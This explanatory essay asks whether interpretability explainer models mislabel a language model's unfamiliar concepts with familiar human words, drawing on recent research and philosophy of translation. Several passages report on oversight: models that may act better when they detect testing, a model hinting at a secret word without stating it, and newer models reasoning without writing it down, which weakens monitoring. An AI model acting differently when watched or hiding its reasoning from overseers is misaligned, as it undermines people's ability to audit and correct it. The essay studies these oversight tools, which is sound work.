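# Do Explainer Models Trained on Human Text Rename Unfamiliar Concepts as Familiar Ones?

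## What is an explainer model?

An explainer model is a language model that describes in words what another language model, called the target model, represents internally. Researchers build explainers because these internal representations consist of far too many numbers for anyone to read. An explainer can be either a modified copy of the target or a separate, usually stronger model.

Explainers learned English mostly from text that people wrote. Target models learned from much the same text, but they are trained to predict text and complete tasks, not to sort the world the way people do, so a target may have learned a distinction that people don't make and have no word for. An explainer asked to describe that distinction may instead name the closest concept people do have, giving the reader a fluent, familiar description with no sign that it is inaccurate. Whether explainers do this is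 partly a question about meaning and partly one for experiment, and most of the relevant experiments date from 2025 and 2026.

### Activations and features

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In the models researchers usually study, this list has several thousand entries. The model turns the last layer's activation into a score for every token that could come next. Activations in the middle layers carry information the model has computed about the text so far, including some that may never appear in its output. Explainer models are meant to describe this information in words.

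A feature is a direction or pattern in activations that researchers treat as one unit of meaning. A single neuron (one number inside a layer) often makes a poor feature because it responds to several unrelated kinds of text. In their survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) attribute this to models storing a vast number of concepts by spreading each one over many neurons. A common remedy is a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. Each direction then counts as a feature, and ideally it responds to one kind of thing.

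Goodfire, an interpretability company, has recently argued that neurons are more readable than people assumed. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that Goodfire's researchers could remove the weakest 92% of neuron activations while raising the model's prediction error by only 2.9%, and that they found most neurons fire in one kind of context and for one reason. Someone still has to describe in words what each neuron responds to.

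### Four ways of getting words out

In the most widely copied method, the explainer reads only text, not activations. Researchers run a large body of text through the target model, collect the passages that activate a feature most strongly, and ask a language model what these passages have in common. It answers with a short label, such as "references to the 1980s". Bills and colleagues at OpenAI set the pattern in 2023, when they had GPT-4 label the neurons of GPT-2 XL, some 307,000 of them. Sparse autoencoders have since raised the number of features into the millions. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo et al., 2024) automates the whole process because people could not label that many by hand. Human text enters the process at several points. The labeling model got its vocabulary from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model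 learns to predict mostly human writing. The passages are usually human writing too, so they show a feature only in cases that someone has written about. Another language model often judges the label by using it to predict where the feature will be active. Feldhus and Kopf list as an open question which kinds of concept the labeling models favor, and whether they favor simple ones, like the names of cities, and miss abstract or relational ones.

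An activation oracle takes in a target model's activations, together with a question. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues give the oracle a prompt that consists of a layer number, a row of placeholder tokens and a question, such as whether the sentiment is positive. While the oracle processes the prompt, their code adds the target's activations at the placeholder positions, after scaling them to the size of the oracle's own activations there. The oracle then answers in ordinary text. The idea goes back to *LatentQA* (2024), in which Pan and colleagues wanted a more expressive method than older probes, which return a number or a single token. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples. Some are questions about instructions that the target model had received ("What is the assistant's tone?"), some are yes-or-no questions from existing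 classification datasets, and the rest require the oracle to guess the words just before or after the point where the activation came from. The oracles therefore learn from human text both in pretraining and in these examples, all of which have correct answers that already exist in words. They can still do more than repeat their input. On models that had learned to hint at a secret word without ever using it, an oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method of looking inside the model. But the oracles were not trained to express uncertainty, and they often answer when their confidence is low.

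A natural language autoencoder describes an activation without being asked a question about it. It consists of two models. The verbalizer takes a single activation and writes a few paragraphs about it, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from those paragraphs. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, trained such a pair to make the rebuilt activation match the original. Training for this match does not require any particular wording, but human text still influences both models in other ways. Both begin as copies of the target model, so they inherit what it learned from human text in pretraining. Both then go through a warm start, a first stage of training on example descriptions. Claude Opus 4.5, which also learned English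 from human text, wrote those descriptions as summaries of the passages that the activations came from.

In one of their examples, Claude Opus 4.6 processed the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. At the line break, before the second line began, the explanation already mentioned rabbits repeatedly. The researchers changed the rabbits to mice in the explanation, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and pushed the model's activation in the direction of the difference between the two results. This worked about half the time, and the most common new endings were "mouse" and "house". So the explanation does track something the model uses, but it also contains inventions. In *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plainer account of the same work, Anthropic points out that the explanation mentions someone wearing a white jacket, which appears nowhere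 in the prompt. Its researchers look for recurring themes in explanations and put little weight on any single claim.

Vocabulary lenses are much cruder and are hardly models at all. The logit lens, an early one, takes an activation from a middle layer and multiplies it by the table that the target model uses at its last layer to score possible next tokens. Each token has a row of numbers in that table, and its score is the dot product of that row with the activation. The scores rank the whole vocabulary, and researchers read the top few entries. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved a newer lens, the Jacobian lens, so that it shows the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, but it too returns tokens. Human text influences a lens through the token list, which developers typically fix before training by counting common strings of characters in a large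 corpus. A lens cannot return "none of these", so some token always ranks first, whatever the activation holds.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues group lenses with sparse autoencoders because both express an activation as a weighted sum of items from a fixed list. But the source of the list matters a good deal for unfamiliar concepts. A lens's list consists of human tokens, while a sparse autoencoder learns its list from the target's activations. An unfamiliar concept could therefore, in principle, get its own entry in the autoencoder's list, with an accurate record of where it is active. Human vocabulary is used only afterward, when a language model labels the entry.

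### Concepts and their nearest names

Interpretability researchers often use the word "concept" to mean something humans can understand. Feldhus and Kopf, for instance, use it for a human-understandable description of a pattern that a model has learned. Under that definition, there can be no concepts that humans couldn't recognize, so we can't ask how explainers treat them. A more neutral definition is that a concept is a way of sorting cases that affects what its holder does. Its extension is the set of cases to which it applies. For a feature in a model, the extension is the set of inputs on which the feature is active.

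The extensions of two concepts can overlap without matching. A simple measure of overlap is the number of cases that fall under both concepts divided by the number that fall under at least one, so 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no shared cases. Two concepts can also match on every case examined so far and still differ on the next one.

An alien concept is one that a model uses but that no human holds and no existing word names. A concept can lack a word without being alien. English has no common word for what happens when two people try to pass each other in a corridor and keep stepping to the same side, but most people have the concept, and a sentence conveys it. A nearest-concept label is the name of the familiar concept that best matches an unfamiliar one in the cases it covers, presented by the explainer as if it were the right name.

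English settlers in North America did something like this when they called a bird with a reddish breast a robin, after the one they knew at home. The American bird is a thrush, and nearly twice as long. Someone in England who read about it in a letter would have pictured the breast correctly and much of the rest of the bird wrongly, and couldn't have told from the letter that the picture was wrong. In America the word soon acquired a second meaning, because people there could see the bird for themselves. People who rely on an explainer are in the same position as the reader in England.

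This fault is harder to catch than the invented white jacket, which anyone can spot by checking the prompt. A nearest-concept label is right about many of the cases, perhaps nearly all, so a reader who checks a few will probably find that it fits.

### Why the question matters now

A misleading label does more harm when people act on it, and people began acting on these labels in 2026, when Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in its pre-deployment safety audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Among other things, the auditors wanted to know whether a model could tell that it was being tested, since a model that can tell may behave better than it otherwise would. The explanations indicated such awareness on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems, compared with less than 1% of the real conversations that Anthropic sampled. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues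 acknowledge that they have no ground truth for these readings, because nobody can observe the model's beliefs directly. Instead, they rewrote the test inputs to be more realistic and found that the readings became rarer. This is decent evidence that the explanations track something related to test awareness. It is weaker evidence that "believes it is being tested" is the right name, because a response to unusually tidy or contrived text might also become rarer with more realistic inputs.

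In May 2026, Anthropic still described the method as too expensive for large-scale monitoring of a model during training. On December 3, Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team had shifted toward research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey also wrote that it had become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring techniques that inspect a model's activations directly, and explainers are one such technique.

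Overseers are under pressure to use explainer models partly because an easier method, reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had warned a day earlier, in its *Technical primer* (2026), that some of the most valuable monitoring methods may get worse as AI advances. If written reasoning keeps becoming less informative, overseers will have to rely more on descriptions of activations, and a monitor that works from those descriptions can flag only what the explainer wrote.

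## Why would an explainer give an unfamiliar concept a familiar name?

The argument that explainers rename unfamiliar concepts has five steps:

1. Some target models use concepts that no human holds.
2. An explainer's words, and its sense of which descriptions are likely, come from human text.
3. The explainer has to write something.
4. So it writes the familiar description that fits best.
5. Nothing in what it writes marks the misfit.

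An explainer that did as well as its vocabulary allowed would still give an unfamiliar concept the name of the nearest familiar one. But each step in the argument holds only under certain conditions, some of which are much easier to meet than others.

### What each step needs

Whether models use concepts that humans lack depends partly on what counts as a concept. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) defines a machine concept as any property whose value depends on some function of the machine, from "the machine refuses to answer" to "neuron 1383 fires". By that definition, every model has concepts that humans lack, so the claim is nearly trivial. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition. Its "xeno-representations", another term for alien concepts, are patterns in activations that track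 some regularity across contexts, reproducibly affect what the model computes next, and match no adequate human concept.

They also offer a counting argument. In an idealized model with infinitely many internal states, there are more ways to divide the states into two groups than there are finite descriptions, so some divisions have no description. Real models have finitely many states, but the possible divisions still far outnumber the available descriptions. A text of 500 tokens, roughly the upper limit for a natural language autoencoder's explanation, can take about 10^2500 forms if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. A set of 8,400 states can be divided into two groups in more ways than that.

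This proves less than it seems to, because nearly all of those divisions are arbitrary and useless to a model. Pierucci and colleagues accept that only experiments can show whether trained models use any of the others. Their better point is that researchers mostly find familiar concepts inside models, but mostly search by choosing a human concept and looking for it, so their failure to find unfamiliar ones is only weak evidence that models lack them.

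It is hard to dispute that an explainer's words come from human text, but the argument also requires them to keep their human meanings through later training, which is less certain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues noticed that the style of the warm-start summaries, short paragraphs with bolded topic headings, persisted to the end of training. Style can persist while words acquire new uses, though. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) addresses vocabulary more directly, pointing out that the verbalizer inherits whatever terms training gave the target for talking about its own states. If the target learned from people to talk about what it "believes" or "wants", the verbalizer can use the same words for any activation they seem to fit.

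An explainer could write in English that no familiar description fits. The argument requires only that training doesn't reward this, but training actually discourages it in natural language autoencoders. Researchers score the rebuilt activations by variance explained, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is a perfect match. If an explanation has no specific content, the reconstructor can do little better than guess that average, while a roughly correct name lets it score higher.

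The explainer must also be good enough to find the closest familiar description. Its mistakes on ordinary text suggest that it often is. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation included the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real set of royal annals that does not appear in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that most false claims were related to the passage in this way. This evidence is only suggestive, because the mistakes were about what a text contained, not about which concept a model was using.

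A poor fit between name and concept may go unmarked because, as Šekrst and Geld point out, training makes explanations fluent whether or not they are accurate. They imagine an explainer that describes a state active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" as the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the mention of apologetic words, so the part about softening bad news could be false without lowering the score or making the explanation read worse. Feature labels carry a similar risk. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), which presents a library of over 33,000 concepts named by a language model, warns that a group of texts with similar wording but no shared meaning can still get a confident, plausible name. A second language model, shown the same texts, may approve it.

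This last step is safer for a single description than for many, because several descriptions of the same feature can be compared. Pierucci and colleagues suggest looking for patterns that stay stable inside the model while their labels keep changing. If an explainer called the same feature "irony" one day and "politeness" the next, the change would reveal the poor fit, but this check would miss a poor fit if the explainer said "irony" every time.

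### A common phrase can beat an exact one

Language models pick words by probability, which allows a more exact version of the argument. By Bayes' rule,

P(description | evidence) ∝ P(description) × P(evidence | description)

The left side is the probability of a description once the explainer has seen the evidence. It is proportional to how common the description is, multiplied by how well it fits, meaning how likely the evidence would be if the description were true.

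Suppose a feature is active on apologies that come before the reader has heard what went wrong, and an explainer has to name the feature from passages on which it is active. "Apologies" is a common word, while the exact description is long and, say, 10,000 times rarer. If one apology in ten comes this early, each passage is ten times more likely under the exact description than under "apologies". After one passage, "apologies" is still favored by 1,000 to 1. After four passages the two are equally likely, and after six the exact description is favored by 100 to 1.

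An ideal reasoner with enough passages would identify the unfamiliar concept correctly, so the argument needs a reason why explainers would not. One reason is the length of the correct description. A language model computes the probability of a text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, so long descriptions start out much less probable than short ones. If each extra word makes a description ten times less probable, and each passage favors the correct description by a factor of ten, then a correct description with forty extra words needs forty passages to become as probable as the shorter one. A concept that takes a paragraph of careful qualification to define could easily need that many extra words.

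Another reason is that the evidence may not distinguish between the candidate concepts. Šekrst and Geld describe a state that is active when a prompt mentions Dallas, Houston or El Paso. It might stand for Texas, for those three cities, or for large cities in the southern United States. Given only a few passages, an explainer would choose "Texas" because people write it most often. A verbalizer works from a single activation instead of a set of passages. That activation may still hold plenty of evidence, but the verbalizer is not guaranteed to weigh it by Bayes' rule. The penalty for drifting from its early wording also favors the usual phrase.

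Developers can't simply remove an explainer's preference for usual descriptions, because it makes the explainer more accurate on familiar concepts, which are probably most of what it has to describe. Similarly, a doctor who suspects a cold before a rare tropical disease is usually right, but occasionally makes a bad mistake for the same reason.

### One word, two words and the part left over

A small geometric example separates several things that can go wrong. Suppose activations have only three numbers and the human language has only two words, one for the direction (1, 0, 0) and one for (0, 1, 0). The model's concept is the direction (0.64, 0.48, 0.60), which has length 1.

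The share of the concept's squared length that a word captures is the square of the matching number. The best single word captures 0.64², or 41%, and the other word captures 0.48², or 23%. The two words are at right angles, so their shares can be added, and together they capture 64%. The remaining 36% lies along the third direction, for which the language has no word.

An explainer that gives only the better word, when it could have used both, loses 23 percentage points that a longer answer would recover. If it picks the wrong word, perhaps because that word is much more common, it captures 23% instead of 41%, and better training might correct the choice. No choice or combination of the two words recovers any of the remaining 36%. Progress on one of these losses can easily be mistaken for progress on another. For example, if longer explanations score higher than single words, the single words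 were leaving something out, but the longer explanations may still leave something out too.

The omission also hides differences between concepts. A second concept, (0.64, 0.48, −0.60), matches the two words exactly as well as the first, so it would get the same description, even though the two concepts are 74 degrees apart. The model could treat them quite differently, but someone reading the explanations wouldn't know there were two.

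A score of 64% would not look alarming. The natural language autoencoders that Anthropic trained for its Claude models explained 0.6 to 0.8 of the variance, so an explanation that missed over a third of a concept could pass as ordinary. The comparison is loose, because the published score averages over many activations and measures them against their mean. What a real explanation misses may also be noise or detail that didn't fit, rather than a concept without a name, and we can't tell which from the score.

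The example understates how many words are available. English has far more words than a typical activation has numbers, so the directions of its words may well span the whole space. Any activation could then be written exactly as a weighted sum of word directions, but an explainer would have to state precise weights for perhaps thousands of words, which no readable description does. Sentences also do more than add words together, but how much that helps is a separate question.

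### The fullest case that machine concepts differ from ours

Everything so far assumes that models have such concepts. The fullest published case that they do is *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), a position paper by Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, three researchers at Google DeepMind. Their main proposal is that people and models should develop new words for each other's concepts. They write openly that they take the difference between human and machine concepts as a premise. They picture human concepts and machine concepts as two overlapping regions, and expect that even the concepts in the overlap would turn out to differ on close inspection.

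Hewitt and colleagues give several reasons to think that machine concepts differ from human ones. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo surprised experts with its 37th move in the second game against Lee Sedol, and went on to win. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the move may have come from a general concept that people still haven't worked out. In chess, Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from the program AlphaZero in 2023 and taught them to four grandmasters, all of whom had won world titles. In 2017 OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron", a single activation that tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would give it a new name, as a reminder that it probably departs from human sentiment in systematic ways. They also cite adversarial examples, such as prompts in which one meaningless word drastically changes a model's response. They expect superhuman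 systems to widen the gap between machine and human concepts, because such systems by definition do things that people don't yet know how to do.

The argument from superhuman ability is the weakest of these. A system can outperform people by applying ordinary concepts faster or to more cases, as a pocket calculator does. Pierucci and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the conclusion, also distinguish between exceeding human abilities and having concepts that humans lack. Move 37 is weak evidence for a similar reason. AlphaGo searched through many possible continuations before it moved, so the move may have come more from calculation than from any concept. Adversarial examples could be evidence of unfamiliar concepts, but they could just as well be defects.

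The chess work is much better evidence, because researchers located particular concepts that experts could learn from. But it supports only part of the argument. The grandmasters did learn the concepts, so these were new to people but people could still understand them. And AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without human games or text, so it is a poor guide to language models. The sentiment neuron did come from a language model, but it supports only the modest claim that a model's version of a familiar concept can match ours imperfectly.

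Hewitt and colleagues also concede that a description in ordinary language may exist for any concept, though perhaps a long and cumbersome one. Their objection is practical. Without the word "house", we would have to describe a house every time we mentioned one, and we couldn't go on to form "houseboat". This supports the claim that short labels will mislead, but gives little support to the claim that no description could succeed.

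A later post about the same research, *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, says more bluntly that human languages as they exist now are "not up to the challenge". It also describes a model that learned a new word from very terse answers and offered "lack" as a synonym. That looked like a mistake until the researchers asked the model for "a lack answer" and got a terse one. An explainer may therefore use a familiar word in an unfamiliar sense, and even a reader who knows English perfectly will then misread it.

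### Philosophers on alien content

The philosophers of language Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever had already raised this possibility in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024). They imagine a community where people have started dying younger and nobody knows why. An AI system analyzes medical records, weather patterns, crime reports and traffic data, and reports that it has found the crucial factor. Its examples are some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system. The factor might be a known disease, an undiscovered one, or something that fits none of our categories, in which case we wouldn't even know what sort of thing to look for. Fluent English output wouldn't tell us which, because a system that prints "Lucie is high risk" could, Cappelen and Dever argue, be using our words to express contents of its own.

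One objection draws on W. V. O. Quine and Donald Davidson, who studied how someone could translate an unknown language by watching its speakers. That procedure may always yield some translation, in which case nothing is untranslatable. Cappelen and Dever reply that it might yield none, because the system may sort things in a way that matches none of our categories. The procedure also relies on speakers having beliefs and desires, which an AI system may lack. An explainer is a translation procedure that always yields something, so getting a result from it doesn't show that a translation exists.

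Quine imagined a linguist who can never be certain what the word "gavagai" refers to. In *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, Demichelis (2026) concludes more broadly from this example that we can hope only for partial interpretations of black-box models. That may be true, but Quine's puzzle also applies to people talking to each other, and they usually understand one another. The puzzle gives no special reason to distrust an explainer when a concept is unfamiliar.

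When an AI system's concept can't be translated into one of ours, Cappelen and Dever suggest "bridging", which means finding a concept of our own that is similar or shares part of its content. A nearest-concept label works the same way, except that people who use bridging know the match is approximate. Cappelen and Dever also consider whether we could acquire the system's concept ourselves. They conclude that AI systems are fundamentally different from us but not alien, partly because people build them to draw distinctions people care about, such as between malignant and benign tumors.

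Matti Eklund, another philosopher, thinks their examples mix very different kinds of strangeness. In *AI and Alien Languages*, Eklund compares the unnamed factor in the lifespan story to "grue", a word Nelson Goodman invented. Something is grue if it is green and someone observes it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody does. This is an odd category, but "grue" is still an ordinary adjective. Eklund thinks a properly alien language would differ in structure. It might have nothing like names and adjectives, or its sentences might not be the kind that can be true or false. Eklund believes such languages are possible, but allows that the most reasonable view may be that AI-written sentences mean what they would if people had written them.

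The renaming argument depends only on concepts like grue, so doubts about structurally alien languages don't weaken it. But Goodman defined "grue" in one English sentence. If the unfamiliar concepts inside models are odd only in the way grue is, an explainer may be able to describe them accurately without new words.

### Where the argument can be resisted

A critic can resist the argument that explainers will give unfamiliar concepts familiar names in four ways. First, sentences may be able to convey what no single word does. Second, the concepts may not be alien, since language models learned from human writing and mostly do work that people understand. Third, even if explainers begin with human habits of description, training may change them, because a verbalizer is rewarded for rebuilding activations rather than for sounding usual. Fourth, vocabularies can grow. People often pick up new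 words from examples, and language models have also learned new words in early experiments.

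## Can a new concept be described in old words?

A sentence can describe a concept that has no word of its own, such as when two people trying to pass each other in a corridor keep stepping to the same side. If the concepts inside models are like this, an explainer could describe even the strangest of them if its descriptions could be long enough, and misleading labels would be the result of descriptions that were too short.

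### The case that anything can be said

In 1969 the philosopher John Searle proposed that "whatever can be meant can be said". Navarro-Reyes (2009), in *Can We Say What We Mean?*, stresses that Searle meant this only in principle. Speakers may lack an expression for what they mean, but they could then learn more of their language or add to it. The principle therefore gives little assurance that an explainer limited to the words it already has can express a new concept.

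Jerrold Katz, a philosopher of language, made a stronger claim, known as effability: every natural language has a sentence for every proposition. Enos (2022), in *Philosophy and Translatability*, finds surprisingly little argument behind it. Katz's evidence was that speakers almost always find a sentence for their thought, and blame themselves when they don't. The linguist Edward Keenan replied that we leave many papers unfinished, and asked how anyone could know that the language wasn't at fault. Katz also identified propositions with the meanings of sentences, which protects the thesis. There are more facts about the real numbers than sentences in English, but Katz answered that effability covers propositions, not facts.

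Defenders of effability point out that one counterexample would refute it and, according to *Words, Propositions, Reference and Meaning* (2024), nobody has produced one. The lack of counterexamples is weaker evidence than it seems because, as Navarro-Reyes explains in discussing Searle, anyone who offers one has to say what the inexpressible content is, and so expresses it.

Expressing something can also be very easy. In *The unthinkable and the ineffable*, Pruss (2025) imagines that Alice is thinking about one fact and no other. We can then stipulate that the sentence "Xyzzies" expresses this fact. Researchers do much the same when they number the features they find. The label "Feature 20,416" refers to exactly the right feature but doesn't describe it. So the useful question is whether old words can describe a new concept well enough for someone to recognize it.

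A new concept can often be described in old words. Enos recounts examples that the linguist Roman Jakobson took from Chukchi, a language of northeastern Siberia, whose speakers called a screw a "rotating nail" and chalk "writing soap". Each phrase combines the label for the nearest familiar concept with a word that corrects it. The correction is only partial, since someone who had never seen chalk might still expect it to lather like soap.

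Mathematicians define new concepts in old words without the remaining error. A whole number is divisible by another if it equals the other times some whole number. A prime is a whole number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. Twin primes are primes that differ by 2. Anyone who can add and multiply can replace each of these terms with its definition and lose no meaning. Quine (1969), in *Epistemology Naturalized*, notes that set theory is enough to construct every concept of classical mathematics in this way. But the constructions get long. In 2002 the logician Adrian Mathias calculated that the Bourbaki group's definition of the number 1 would take more than four trillion symbols if written out in full. So mathematicians need their new words in practice, even though they could do without them in principle.

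### When a definition exists

A concept can be defined in a vocabulary only if any two cases that match on every term in the vocabulary also match on the concept. This is because no sentence built from those terms can be true of one such case and false of the other.

Suppose a vocabulary can describe only which words a sentence contains. The concept "contains 'dog' or 'cat' but not both" passes the test, because it applies to both or neither of any two sentences with the same words. The concept "a man gets bitten" fails, because "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same words, but the man gets bitten only in the first. No definition in this vocabulary will work, however long, but adding the single predicate "comes before" would make one possible.

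If a vocabulary has finitely many yes-or-no predicates, and we can combine them with "and", "or" and "not", then any concept that passes the test can also be defined in that vocabulary. We can list every kind of case to which the concept applies and join the items with "or".

English can, in principle, describe every feature of a language model that reads text. Each feature is activated by a set of texts, and English can distinguish any two texts by quoting them. Because models have a maximum input length, the number of possible inputs is finite, so a complete list of the inputs that activate a feature would define it.

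Being able to describe a concept by listing every input it applies to is little reassurance, because the list would be far too long to write down and wouldn't tell a reader what the inputs have in common. A useful description has to rely on properties that people can recognize without the list, and those properties may well not be enough to describe the concept.

### How long the definition would be

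Even a concept that passes the test may have no definition short enough to read. Twenty yes-or-no predicates distinguish 2^20, or 1,048,576, kinds of case. A concept can include or exclude each kind, so the predicates can define 2^1,048,576 concepts, or about 10^315,653. There are only about 10^2,500 possible 500-token explanations, enough to define a tiny fraction of these concepts. Most would need at least 63,000 tokens, about the length of a short novel.

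As with the earlier count of possible divisions, this doesn't settle the matter, because nearly all of these concepts are arbitrary. Even if you learned how one applies to a million kinds of case, you couldn't infer how it applies to the remaining 48,576. Training rewards a model for doing well on text it hasn't seen, so it favors concepts that follow some pattern, which can usually be described more briefly.

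For example, a concept might give each of the twenty predicates a weight and apply whenever the total passes a threshold. Features that are directions in activations work in roughly this way. At most 2^400 concepts, or about 10^120, have this form, so there are more than enough short texts to give each one its own description. The descriptions could even be readable. Doctors use checklists that give points for age, blood pressure and various symptoms, and recommend treatment above a certain score. Such a concept may have no everyday name, but someone new to the checklist can apply it correctly.

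The checklist helps only if the reader understands the items on it. If the twenty predicates were unfamiliar, an explainer would have to describe each one first, perhaps using other unfamiliar predicates. The full description could grow quickly, as it does in mathematics. So the counting argument shows that some possible concepts are hopeless to describe, but whether the learned concepts are among them depends on what they are built from and how.

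A description also relies on what its reader takes for granted. Recanati (2002), in *The limits of expressibility*, discusses examples from Searle's later work. A customer who orders a steak doesn't add that it shouldn't arrive encased in concrete. "Cut the grass" and "cut the cake" use the same verb, but someone who ran a lawnmower over a cake wouldn't be obeying the second instruction. A speaker can spell out any one of these assumptions, but the extra words rely on further assumptions, so nobody can spell out all of them. This rarely causes trouble between people, who share most of the assumptions. But a model's concept might depart from them in a way that neither the explainer nor the reader would think to mention.

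### What translators can and can't do

Philosophers have argued about a similar problem for decades, mostly in connection with foreign languages or rival scientific theories. In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) describes how the linguist who puzzles over "gavagai" would translate the whole language. The linguist can match some sentences to what is happening nearby. For the rest, the linguist has to guess which parts of the foreign speech work like which parts of English, which Quine calls an "outright projection of prior linguistic habits". He holds that two sets of guesses could fit all of the speakers' behavior and still give incompatible translations. Even a translation manual that works smoothly is not proof of success, because many of its translations can't be independently checked.

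One of Quine's examples closely resembles a nearest-concept label. Certain islanders reportedly call pelicans their half-brothers. They have a short sentence that they accept when they see either a half-brother or a pelican, but presumably none as short for half-brothers alone. English has a short expression for half-brothers but not for both together. A translator who writes "half-brother" will be right when the islanders see a half-brother but wrong when they see a pelican. A longer English phrase can cover both cases, such as Quine's "half-brother or totem associate".

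Quine adds that when foreign speakers seem very much like us, we may have read our own habits into their speech more thoroughly. Likewise, if an explainer describes everything in a model in familiar human terms, those descriptions may reflect the explainer more than the model. Quine's more radical conclusion, that there is often no fact about which translation is right, applies less well here, because researchers can check whether a label matches the inputs that activate a feature.

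Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argues that the idea of a completely untranslatable set of concepts makes no sense. The sentences expressing those concepts would have to be largely true but impossible to translate. But we can only say when a foreign sentence is true by stating the conditions in our own language, and doing so translates it. Davidson concludes that we can't understand truth, as applied to a language, independently of translation.

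Davidson considers whether languages could differ by stages, so that we can translate Saturnian into English and Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. He asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating Plutonian. If they told us so, we would have to wonder whether we had translated them correctly. We are in a similar position with explainers unless we have some check on them besides their own words.

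Davidson's argument leaves room for local failures of translation, so it doesn't rule out an explainer labeling an unfamiliar concept with the nearest familiar one. He accepts that one language may have simple predicates whose extensions no predicate in another language matches. We can make sense of such gaps when most of the language around them can be translated. A language model with a few alien concepts among many familiar ones would be such a case.

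Davidson also thinks an interpreter has to assume that speakers are right about most things. If a friend with good eyesight points to a ketch, a kind of sailing boat, and calls it a yawl, a slightly different kind, the friend is probably using the word "yawl" differently rather than making a mistake about the boat. Researchers face the same choice if an explainer labels a feature "sarcasm" and the feature is active on a sincere compliment. They could conclude that the model has mistaken the compliment for sarcasm, but it may be more reasonable to conclude that the label is wrong.

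In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel objected that Davidson ties what exists too closely to what we can think. Nagel imagined people whose mental age never passes nine. They could never understand a great deal of the world, but they would be wrong to conclude that it didn't exist. We may likewise be unable to understand truths that some other mind could grasp. A review of the book in The New York Review of Books compared our possible limits in physics to a dog's in calculus.

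*Thomas Nagel's view that Davidson is an idealist*, a reply on Davidson's behalf, points out that a truth can be stated in words we know and still be too hard for us to understand. Children often know every word in a sentence they can't follow. An explainer might therefore write an accurate description in everyday English that no reader can understand, and a better vocabulary would not necessarily help. Nagel shows that concepts beyond our understanding are possible, but gives no reason to think that current models have them.

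In the late 1960s and 1970s, as *Kuhn on Translation* (2024) recounts, the historian of science Thomas Kuhn pictured scientists on either side of a scientific revolution as members of different language communities who have to become translators. His later paper *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* made the distinction that is most useful here, between translating a language and learning it. People can learn a second language from its speakers and use it well, yet be unable to translate some of its sentences into their first. Kuhn thought Quine's linguist was really learning a language, and might or might not end up able to translate it.

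Kuhn's main example is phlogiston, a substance that eighteenth-century chemists believed burning materials gave off. A historian can explain that Joseph Priestley's "dephlogisticated air" was often what we call oxygen. But writing "oxygen" throughout would hide why Priestley grouped certain experiments together. Modern readers have to learn several of the old terms at once, from examples of how chemists used them. They can then follow the texts, even though no modern word means "phlogiston".

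In Kuhn's terms, an explainer could have learned a target model's concept without being able to translate it. It would sort new cases as the target does but keep describing the concept incorrectly. Poor descriptions alone therefore don't show that an explainer lacks a concept, so researchers should also ask it to pick out examples.

A failure of translation doesn't rule out comparison either. *Incommensurability, Translation and Understanding* argues that we can compare the content of two theories even if their terms differ in meaning, because the terms may still refer to some of the same things. Similarly, a researcher can measure how much the cases a feature applies to overlap with cases of irony, even without a translation for the feature.

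### A familiar word that fits so far

Nelson Goodman's example of grue shows why a good fit to the evidence can mislead. Every emerald examined so far is green, and because the date in the definition has not arrived, every one is also grue. The evidence therefore fits the claim that all emeralds are green and the claim that all emeralds are grue equally well. The claims differ only about emeralds that nobody examines before that date, which should be green under the first claim and blue under the second.

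Whether "green" looks simpler than "grue" depends on the words you start with. If you start with "green" and "blue", you need to mention a date to define "grue". Goodman introduced another word, "bleen", for things that are blue if someone observes them before the date and green otherwise. A speaker who started with "grue" and "bleen" would need to mention the date to define "green", which would apply to things that are grue if someone observes them before the date and bleen otherwise.

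Ordinary concepts can behave like this too. Suppose that researchers in 2025 study a feature that is active on the name of every year up to 2025 and on no later one. They might label it "years that have already begun", which would fit every case. "Years up to 2025" would fit as well, but it seems oddly specific. In 2026, the first label would also cover 2026, but the feature would still be inactive on that year because the model hasn't changed. The more specific label would therefore be the correct one.

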